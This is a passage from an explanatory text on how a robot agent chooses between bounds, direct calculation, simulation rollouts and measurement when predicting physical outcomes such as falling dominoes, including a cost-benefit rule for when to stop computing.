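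|---|---|---|
| A rule or bound decides the outcome | Answer without a rollout | Two dominoes are missing |
| The motion has a simple formula | Calculate the result directly | A block slides to a stop |
| The outcome is open but the properties are known | Run a few rollouts | The row is complete and ends at a light glass |
| The rollouts disagree because a property is uncertain | Measure that property | One domino may be much heavier than the rest |
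| Measuring is slow or risky | Choose an action that works either way | The robot moves the glass |

The agent also has to decide when to stop calculating. A simple rule is to continue only if

(chance that the result changes the action) × (loss avoided by the change) > cost of the calculation

If the robot will move the glass whatever a rollout predicts, the rollout has no chance of changing the action and wastes computation, however little it uses. If a mistake would break something valuable and five rollouts have split three to two, many more may be worth running. The agent has to guess how likely a result is to change the action, and a poor guess can make it stop too soon. A designer might therefore require a minimum number of rollouts before any action that the robot can't undo.

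The assumptions behind a shortcut need checking. The reach calculation for a domino assumes that nothing pushes its foot forward, and the energy bound for the jug assumes that the dominoes contain no springs and that the table is level. Bounds are attractive largely because these conditions are few and fairly easy to inspect. It is harder to list the conditions for a rule based on experience, such as "closely spaced rows fall". The example row with 10 mm gaps is an exception to that rule when the first domino starts from its balance point.

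Bounds are also useful after a rollout. Davis and Marcus point out that a system that can only simulate cannot notice when its simulation produces nonsense. If a rollout shows the twenty dominoes knocking over the one-kilogram jug, the agent can tell from the energy bound that the scene or the engine has a fault, and look for it before acting.
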